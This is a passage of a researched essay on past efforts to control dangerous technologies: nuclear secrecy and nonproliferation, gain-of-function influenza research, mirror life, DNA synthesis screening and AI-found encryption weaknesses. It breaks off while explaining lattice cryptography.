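| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

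Denaturing meant mixing the fuel with something that made it useless for bombs and was hard to remove. The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied these negotiations for lessons about technologies such as AI. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), they say that denaturing is not technically possible. That is too strong for uranium, because most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. But no country has a comparable treatment for plutonium, so part of the line between safe and dangerous activities was in the wrong place from the start. Barnard and colleagues expected to redraw the line as science advanced, which was one reason they wanted the Authority to do its own research, even on bombs.

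A monopoly on bomb material would be dangerous if one country captured it. The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. But this would put plants within reach of several countries. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country that seized one might build a bomb in 12 months, while a country starting from nothing might need several years (Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the full speech).

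### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add punishment for violations. The consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that punishment must be swift and sure, and that no country should be able to veto it, not even the five permanent members of the Security Council, who can veto the Council's other decisions.

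Zaidi and Dafoe also object to the order of the steps. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, which would have revealed Soviet reserves while the United States still had its bombs and could pull out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Baruch was not solely to blame, since the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had also set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

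Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the steps in the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Each superpower therefore wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Under the Soviet plan, each state would punish its own violators. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. The Soviet Union could veto these, however.

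On 30 December 1946, the commission voted 10–0 for Baruch's principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council. The vote only sent a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. By then Gromyko had accepted majority decisions in everyday inspection and disagreed only about punishment.

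That remaining disagreement mattered less than both sides claimed. Under any voting rule, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would still have to decide whether to go to war. Acheson and Wallace criticised Baruch's stand on the veto for this reason. Talks continued into 1948 without result, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov's proposal for permanent international inspection, but the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions that this does not mean Stalin wanted an agreement, since he had good reason to offer a coherent alternative while criticising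 the American plan. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

Many American officials were just as reluctant. They wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. One war plan assumed the monopoly would last until 1956. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

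"Overdetermined" may still be slightly too strong. Zaidi and Dafoe think the outcome might have changed if, for example, Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, which would have required only a little bad luck with his health. They also warn against concluding much from the outcome of a single case.

One general lesson drawn from the negotiations is that governments may adopt radical proposals when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics has just failed. The negotiations only partly support this. Acheson's committee endorsed the consultants' plan, and its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. But by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The episode shows that a government may offer to share a monopoly, but it is much weaker evidence that a government would go through with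 the offer.

Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. In 1946 international inspectors could have revealed Soviet targets to American bombers. Later history suggests that this obstacle to inspection can shrink. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile bases. By then both could retaliate after any attack, so they had less to lose by revealing where their missiles were. The obstacle is greatest when only one side has the weapon, which is also when a single owner would be most useful.

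The American monopoly was dangerous too. Several generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist, called on the United States to threaten war. But the public was tired of fighting, and a war would have been extremely costly. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence also helped keep the peace, because officials who thought a Soviet bomb was years away saw little need to hurry and might have been more willing to attack if they had known how close it was.

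### "Born secret" knowledge

While the UN talks were going on, Congress chose secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave the government a monopoly on fissile material within the United States and created a category of information, "restricted data", that covers almost everything about making nuclear weapons and fissile material. Other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is *born secret*. The restriction applies as soon as someone has the idea, even a private citizen working from public sources, and lasts until the government lifts it.

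Deciding what to keep secret had already proved difficult. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the bomb project. Groves supported publication, partly to show people what they were allowed to discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. For the second edition, Groves removed a reference to an unexpected problem with the American reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions, noticed the cut, and could tell from it that the passage was important.

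In the spring of 1964, four countries had nuclear weapons and China was about to become the fifth, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts. The laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know how much protection secrecy still gave. Its Nth Country Experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The laboratory hired three physicists, Dave Dobson, David Pipkorn and Rob Selden, who were recent PhDs with little or no experience in nuclear physics. It asked them to design a weapon powerful enough to matter in war, using only unclassified information.

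Working part-time, they produced a design in about three years. Nobody built it, and the laboratory judged it with a "hypothetical test". The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* reports the official conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, concludes that people with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb, though nobody has built or tested the design. Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 8* (2012) makes the more important objection that a design on paper is far from a bomb. A country would still have to produce the fissile material, make the parts and put them together without killing its own engineers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that secrecy did not keep most countries from having a bomb. Secrecy may still have caused some delay.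 When the government released part of the laboratory's report in 1995, after a request from the National Security Archive, it censored even the list of public works that the physicists had read. A good reading list could save another team some of those three years.

The born-secret rule had its main court test in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation, whereas wrongly blocking it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press. His reasoning resembles the argument for central control.

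The ban lasted six months. During the appeal it emerged that the library at Los Alamos had left secret reports on the subject on its open shelves by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Chuck Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No higher court ever decided whether the government can constitutionally apply the born-secret rule to private citizens. The lawsuit had drawn attention to the article and suggested that Morland was largely right. There is no public evidence that he helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, but only a country that could already make atomic bombs could have used what he wrote.

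### The treaty, the inspectors and the Khan network

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Unlike the authority the consultants had proposed, it owns no mines and runs no enrichment plants. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

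The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave the agency most of its work. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they may develop nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 countries have joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

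The agency's checks, known as *safeguards*, work like an audit. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where it is. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, put seals on containers and install cameras. They aim to detect any diversion of material before the country can turn it into a bomb.

The treaty allows countries to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so inspectors again have to judge intentions. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. An additional voluntary agreement, drawn up in 1997, gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples to look for undeclared work.

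Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that, according to critics, the promise of peaceful technology has led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for selling nuclear equipment and materials.

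A Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, found ways around such controls. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that did research for a European enrichment company, and he took home designs for its centrifuges and the names of its suppliers. Centrifuges can enrich uranium in much smaller buildings and with far less electricity than the American wartime plants needed. Barnard and colleagues had allowed for such a change in 1946, when they wrote that the enormous size of those plants was "not a law of nature".

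Khan's work helped Pakistan build its bomb. From the late 1980s his network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, ordering parts from companies in several countries. Libya also received a weapon design. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya abandoned its programme.

Secrecy had failed completely in this case, and export controls had failed for more than a decade. Yet Libya never got an enrichment plant working, even with money, drawings and thousands of parts. Pakistan and Iran, which had far more trained engineers, did. The difficulty of making fissile material protected the world better than the secrecy of the instructions, though it protected less against countries with a strong technical workforce.

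### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s, as Amusing Planet's *The 1967 Experiment That Proved Anyone Can Design a Nuclear Weapon* (2023) recounts. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

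Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted them. The difference between his warning and the outcome is therefore not a measure of what the treaty achieved.

The scarcity of fissile material best explains why no terrorist group has a nuclear weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted nuclear weapons in the early 1990s and looked for uranium in Australia. Treaties and alliances could not have deterred it. It turned to nerve gas, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. But scarcity does not explain why Japan itself has not built nuclear weapons, since it can enrich uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium.

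Alliances better explain why Japan has not built nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend Japan, West Germany and South Korea, which gave them less reason to build their own. In the 1970s it also pressured South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to weapons. Trager considers security guarantees important because they reassure countries that would otherwise find nonproliferation threatening. But guarantees are not always enough, since Britain and France built bombs despite having American protection.

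The treaty's own effect is harder to isolate, because countries that had already decided against the bomb were the most willing to sign. Sweden had seriously studied nuclear weapons and was abandoning the option when it joined. The treaty still made it easier for countries to keep to such decisions, since each could see that its neighbours were also subject to inspection. But it could not stop a determined government from leaving. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

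Some governments decided the bomb was not worth having. South Africa gave up its weapons around 1990, when the wars on its borders were ending and its white government was preparing to give up power. No treaty had forced it to, and it already knew how to enrich uranium.

These explanations work together, because the need for fissile material made weapons programmes slow and fairly visible, which gave other governments time to offer protection or apply pressure. Bostrom's easy nukes would leave no time for either. But scarcity did not limit the arsenals of countries that could already produce the material. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

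### The nuclear regime in 2026

As of 2026, nonproliferation is faring better than arms control among the countries that already have nuclear weapons. No new country has tested a bomb since North Korea. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and China has been quickly enlarging its arsenal.

Iran has put the greatest strain on the inspection system. It is a party to the treaty and insists that its enrichment is peaceful. The 1946 plan would have made its first enrichment plant illegal from the day construction began, whereas under the treaty diplomats spent more than twenty years arguing about what its plants were for. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and hard to justify by civilian needs. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations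 on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Inspectors lost access to the damaged sites, and at the beginning of 2026 they still could not verify where the enriched uranium was.

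## Biology: influenza experiments, mirror life and DNA synthesis screening

Iran needed years and large plants to enrich its uranium, and inspectors can weigh uranium. A virus or bacterium copies itself, so the amount in a freezer is a poor measure of the danger. Laboratories all over the world also keep dangerous germs for good reasons, mostly to prevent or treat disease. Governments and scientists have therefore tried other controls, which include withholding details of finished research, preventing a discovery, and checking who orders DNA.

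### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the bird flu strain H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers before publication. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces fourteen years of American rules back to that request.

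The board had no legal power over the journals, but it unanimously asked them to publish the general conclusions and leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It called the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude". Its members were thinking mainly of bioterrorism and wrote little about laboratory accidents, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB*.

Both journals agreed in principle, on condition that the American government set up a system for giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them (Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). The government had no such system. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting advised publishing both papers in full. At the end of March the board reversed its position, backing Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by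 12 votes to 6.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. After reading the revised papers and hearing from the researchers, the majority concluded that the altered viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could soon misuse the results. Knowing which mutations mattered might help health officials spot dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The majority also feared that countries where H5N1 was circulating would stop cooperating if the United States held back useful findings.

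The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus seemed as lethal as the natural strain and that his paper could lead directly to misuse. They also doubted the benefits, because a virus in the wild might evolve differently from one in a laboratory, and surveillance was too weak to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. Eighteen experts who had read the same manuscript therefore disagreed about a basic fact, the lethality of the virus. Any scheme that relies on a small body to judge what is too dangerous to know could face the same problem.

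The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*, and granted it in April. Both papers appeared by the end of June. Nobody is known to have misused them, although an attacker would not disclose having used them.

All eighteen board members agreed that research of this kind needed oversight long before a manuscript was ready, because by then several laboratories, reviewers and editors would already know the result. The board also wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them, but more than a decade passed before a leading journal used one.

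### From a moratorium to a funding ban

In January 2012, while the board was still deliberating, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues in flu research announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The moratorium lasted a year. In 2013 the American health department set conditions for funding such work. The most important, according to Epstein, was that the virus could arise in nature, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Research on a virus that could not arise in nature would protect people only against a threat the research itself had created.

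Accidents soon worried officials as much as terrorists did. In 2014 leading government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved an enhanced virus, but the laboratories should have been among the safest in the country. Withholding papers could not prevent leaks, so in October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

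People call these experiments *gain-of-function* research, although the term strictly covers any research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Supporters argue that viruses will mutate whether or not anyone studies them, and that it is better to learn in advance which mutations are dangerous. A group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka said that laboratories could do the work safely, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to compare reliably with the risks. Critics replied that computer models, better vaccines and other safer research could provide much of the same benefit. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the promised benefits had yet to appear five years after the ferret papers.

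Neither side had enough data to settle the matter. No single American body collects reports of laboratory accidents, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so nobody can say how often an enhanced virus is likely to escape. Five years is also a short time to judge basic research. But the critics had the better case for making scientists name a specific benefit first, because a failed study normally wastes only a grant, while an escaped pandemic virus could kill people with no connection to the laboratory.

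The health department ended its pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review of proposals for research that might create a pandemic virus. In seven years it reviewed only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens, though several of them may have worked at the same place. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the research, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

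Differing definitions also confused the public debate. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where Covid-19 first appeared, and Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it only for work that met the conditions for special review. There is still no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with an infected animal.

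A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. It dropped the No Blue Sky principle, which Epstein found hard to explain. The day before the start date, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended funding for research that might be dangerous. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new rules.

The United States Government (2026) finally issued its new policy on 20 July. Earlier rules mostly required a review of risky projects, but the new policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of result if they "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These results include making a pathogen more transmissible, weakening the effect of a vaccine and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy covers all pathogens instead of a fixed list. A single independent board must examine borderline projects, and an institution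 that breaks the rules can lose federal money for life sciences for up to five years.

The wording leaves much to that board's judgment, since significant negative consequences could mean a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or only trade losses for farmers. Under a footnote, officials should also weigh possible medical benefits, which makes the ban less absolute than it sounds. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the ban's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The microbiologists' society ASM objects that the ban could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief calls for spending on safer laboratories instead (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

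The restrictions have already held up research on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned the disease, and these projects remained suspended under the new policy, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the board and until mid-November to tell institutions how to comply, although another passage gives them until January 2027 to issue guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the board is set up and the guidance is issued. NIH has also drafted new safety rules for work with any biological hazard and took comments on them until 19 October (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

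The government's rules still apply mainly to institutions that receive federal funds. These institutions must report risky work even when others pay for it, but institutions without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Epstein points out that extending the rules to all such research would require a new law, or new regulations under an existing one. Other countries can also fund research that the United States refuses to fund.

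### Stopping before the discovery: mirror life

The flu researchers were defending work they had already done, but with *mirror life*, scientists have tried to stop a whole line of research before it succeeds. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one of them. The amino acids in its proteins are almost all left-handed, and its sugars are right-handed. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once. Scientists would have to make one in a laboratory, and they have not yet done so.

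Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because their molecules are reversed. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape all of them. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most antibiotics would not work against it. WHO thinks that scientists could, with great difficulty, develop new medicines and vaccines for people, but that protecting every threatened species would probably be impossible.

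*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out these risks in *Science* in December 2024. Its 38 authors, from nine countries, published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. They also asked other scientists to look for mistakes in the analysis. A German government committee on biological safety examined it independently in 2025 and supported the main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025).

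Several of the scientists who warned against mirror life had wanted to make it themselves. In 2019 the National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars for work to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", and recipients of that grant signed the warning (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). The biochemist Kate Adamala, who also signed it, changed her mind about the work. She says she could list the steps still needed to build a mirror cell, and that none depends on a breakthrough that might never come (Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Her warning is more persuasive because she stood to advance her career by ignoring the danger.

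The researchers were also giving up very little. Single mirror molecules cause little concern, and they could be used in long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror bacteria might one day manufacture such molecules cheaply, but WHO expects chemists to be able to make enough without them. Nobody has a stock of mirror bacteria or a product that depends on them, and no government has built its defence around them, as the United States had around the atomic bomb by 1946.

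The warning about mirror life still carried an information hazard, as Szilard's would have in Bostrom's story of easy nukes. Publishing it was less risky, though, because building a mirror organism would take large investments and major technical advances, so a reader could not build one in a garage. The case comes close to Ćirković's hope of leaving black balls in the urn.

Many bodies have since supported the warning. Participants at a 2025 conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, and some funders have refused to pay for such work (The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*). In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.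 The American policy of July 2026 classes creating mirror organisms as dangerous research, so federal money cannot pay for it. This closes part of a gap Epstein noticed in the 2024 policy, which covered changes to existing pathogens and could have missed an organism built from scratch.

By September 2026 no government had passed a law against making mirror life, according to 虎嗅网. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international group that is drafting recommendations on where to set the limits.

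Limits are harder to agree on when the research could also help drug developers. Some scientists would forbid mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the cell's machines for making proteins, because they could be a decisive step towards a living mirror cell. But they could also make useful mirror proteins. A ban that covered only the final step towards a mirror cell would let a laboratory do nearly all the work legally, and someone reckless could then finish it. Banning the work too early would keep chemists from developing promising medicines because of a danger that may be decades away.

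WHO reports an estimate that the ability to make mirror life is at least ten years away, and GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) puts most experts' estimates at one to three decades. If AI made research ten times as fast, three decades of work would take three years. The time needed to grow and test cells would probably limit that speedup, but governments may still have less than a decade to write laws.

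### Screening orders for DNA

Voluntary restraint and funding rules mostly influence scientists who want to keep their reputations and grants. DNA suppliers can also notice people who care about neither. Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually send its sequence to a company that makes the molecule and ships it to them, so the company sees the sequence before the customer receives the DNA.

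DNA synthesis companies screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. A specialist reviews any match, because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. The company also checks whether the customer is a real person, works at a real institution and has a plausible use for the order. If the answers are poor, it can ask for more evidence, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

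Large suppliers began screening before any law required it. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening standard and say they account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. Governments later issued mostly advice rather than binding rules.

| Place | Measure | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Screening guidance of 2010, revised in 2023 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
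| United States | Federal framework of 2024 | Researchers buying DNA with federal money, had it taken full effect |
| Britain | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers, once the Parliament and member states adopt it |

The American framework would have used the government's buying power to promote screening, by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. President Trump's May 2025 order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The July 2026 policy on dangerous research imposes duties on scientists, institutions and funding agencies, but not on DNA suppliers. A Senate bill introduced early in 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make screening compulsory. Suppliers everywhere must still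 obey existing laws on exports and on possessing listed pathogens, but those laws cover only some of the orders that careful screening would flag.

At the beginning of 2026, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union required every supplier to screen every order. Screening costs money and delays deliveries, so a company that skips it can undercut competitors that screen. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers orders that screening was meant to catch, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. A rule that binds only publicly funded buyers would also leave out private ones. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine may not need a supplier, so it could avoid screening unless the machine's maker builds in checks.

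DNA is thus a much weaker chokepoint than uranium. Even perfect screening would not stop someone who already had a dangerous organism or could collect one from nature. But the precaution would be a small burden. An honest scientist would lose perhaps a few days on an unusual order, and no authority would have to decide what people may read or study. The checks would also remain spread across many companies, making them harder for any one government or firm to abuse. Compulsory screening is therefore easier to defend than most forms of control, even if one is fairly optimistic about how few people would misuse DNA.

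### Sharing hazardous data with some people

Screening software can only stop what it recognises. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs missed them, and that updating the programs fixed most of this weakness. The team, led from Microsoft, practised coordinated disclosure by working with the programs' makers on the updates before publishing the study in *Science*, about two years after the project began.

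The team then had to decide how to share its data, a problem the journals had failed to solve in 2012. Other scientists needed the data to check the study and improve the software, but the same data might help an attacker. *Science* agreed to publish the article without releasing all the data and code to the public. A nonprofit in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive material and has sorted it into tiers, from fairly harmless summaries to the most hazardous data and code.

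Anyone who wants access has to give IBBIS their name, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts judges whether the applicant is genuine, whether the purpose is legitimate and how much of the material it requires. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the data and keep it confidential. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work. The terms allow IBBIS to release material that is no longer hazardous, and to hand everything to another trusted body if it closes.

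This is close to what the American advisory board asked for after the flu dispute, and it has a better chance of working because the arrangements were ready before publication. The public can read the main finding, and specialists can check it. The committee is the weak point because it may wrongly trust an applicant with impressive credentials or turn away a good scientist from a little-known university. Nobody can recall a file once an approved user has leaked it. A private foundation's judgement is probably good enough for one study, but if hundreds of hazardous datasets were controlled this way, its decisions would need an appeal process and some public supervision.

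Some scientists want tiered access to the data used to train AI models in biology. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a proposal by Jassi Pannu and others published in *Science* in February 2026, recommended *biosecurity data levels*, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all biological data would stay open. The higher levels would cover a small share of new data, chiefly measurements that link a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers could work with these data inside secure computer systems. Some developers already leave data out of training voluntarily. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

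Restricting data before anyone has collected or shared it is far easier than recalling it. The proposal can do little about data that is already public, since someone can still download it and train a model on it. It would also hinder the people who make vaccines and treatments, because they need the same information about a virus as an attacker does. Pannu and the other proponents therefore have to keep the restricted share small, and somebody has to decide which measurements belong in it before knowing what a future model could learn from them. The American policy of July 2026 does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution that the government has listed as a concern. For all other computational research, it only sets up a group of officials to monitor how AI is changing biology.

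## Encryption weaknesses found by unreleased AI models in 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government but would not tell the public which kinds of encryption were weak or how to attack them. This is the clearest case so far of developers withholding discoveries made by their AI systems. Encryption is much harder to fix than DNA screening, because almost every phone, bank and government office depends on it. When researchers showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins to get past DNA screening, only a few makers of screening software had to update their programs.

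Five days earlier, Anthropic had published an attack, found by one of its unreleased models, on a newer kind of encryption that uses mathematical objects called lattices. The attack can't be used in practice. Many people confused it with the secret weaknesses, although the companies say the two are unrelated.

### What public-key encryption rests on

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets. The recipient publishes a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. The two keys are mathematically related, so the system is secure only if working out the private key from the public one takes too long to be practical. The same mathematics provides digital signatures, which phones use to check that an update comes from its maker.

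RSA, an encryption system from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The key's owner multiplies two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product n along with a number e. To encrypt a message m, the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. The owner decrypts the result by raising it to a private power d and again keeping the remainder after dividing by n. The owner chooses d so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

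If p is 3, q is 11 and e is 3, then n is 33 and d is 7. To encrypt the message 4, the sender divides 4³ = 64 by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The recipient decrypts it by dividing 31⁷ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone can factor 33 and so find d, but the n in a typical RSA key today has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits.

Elliptic-curve systems use a different problem. The private key is a secret number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a starting point on a curve to itself that many times. On a 256-bit curve, the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that nobody knows how hard such problems are. People trust them because many capable mathematicians have failed to solve them, but that is weaker evidence now that AI systems can prove theorems those mathematicians could not.

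In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. Nobody has built one large enough, and Recht notes in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026) that many people doubt anyone ever will. NIST, the American standards agency, still published standards in 2024 for *post-quantum* encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker sees many equations whose unknowns are secret whole numbers, and each equation's answer is slightly wrong. School algebra would solve the equations if the answers were exact, but the errors make it fail.

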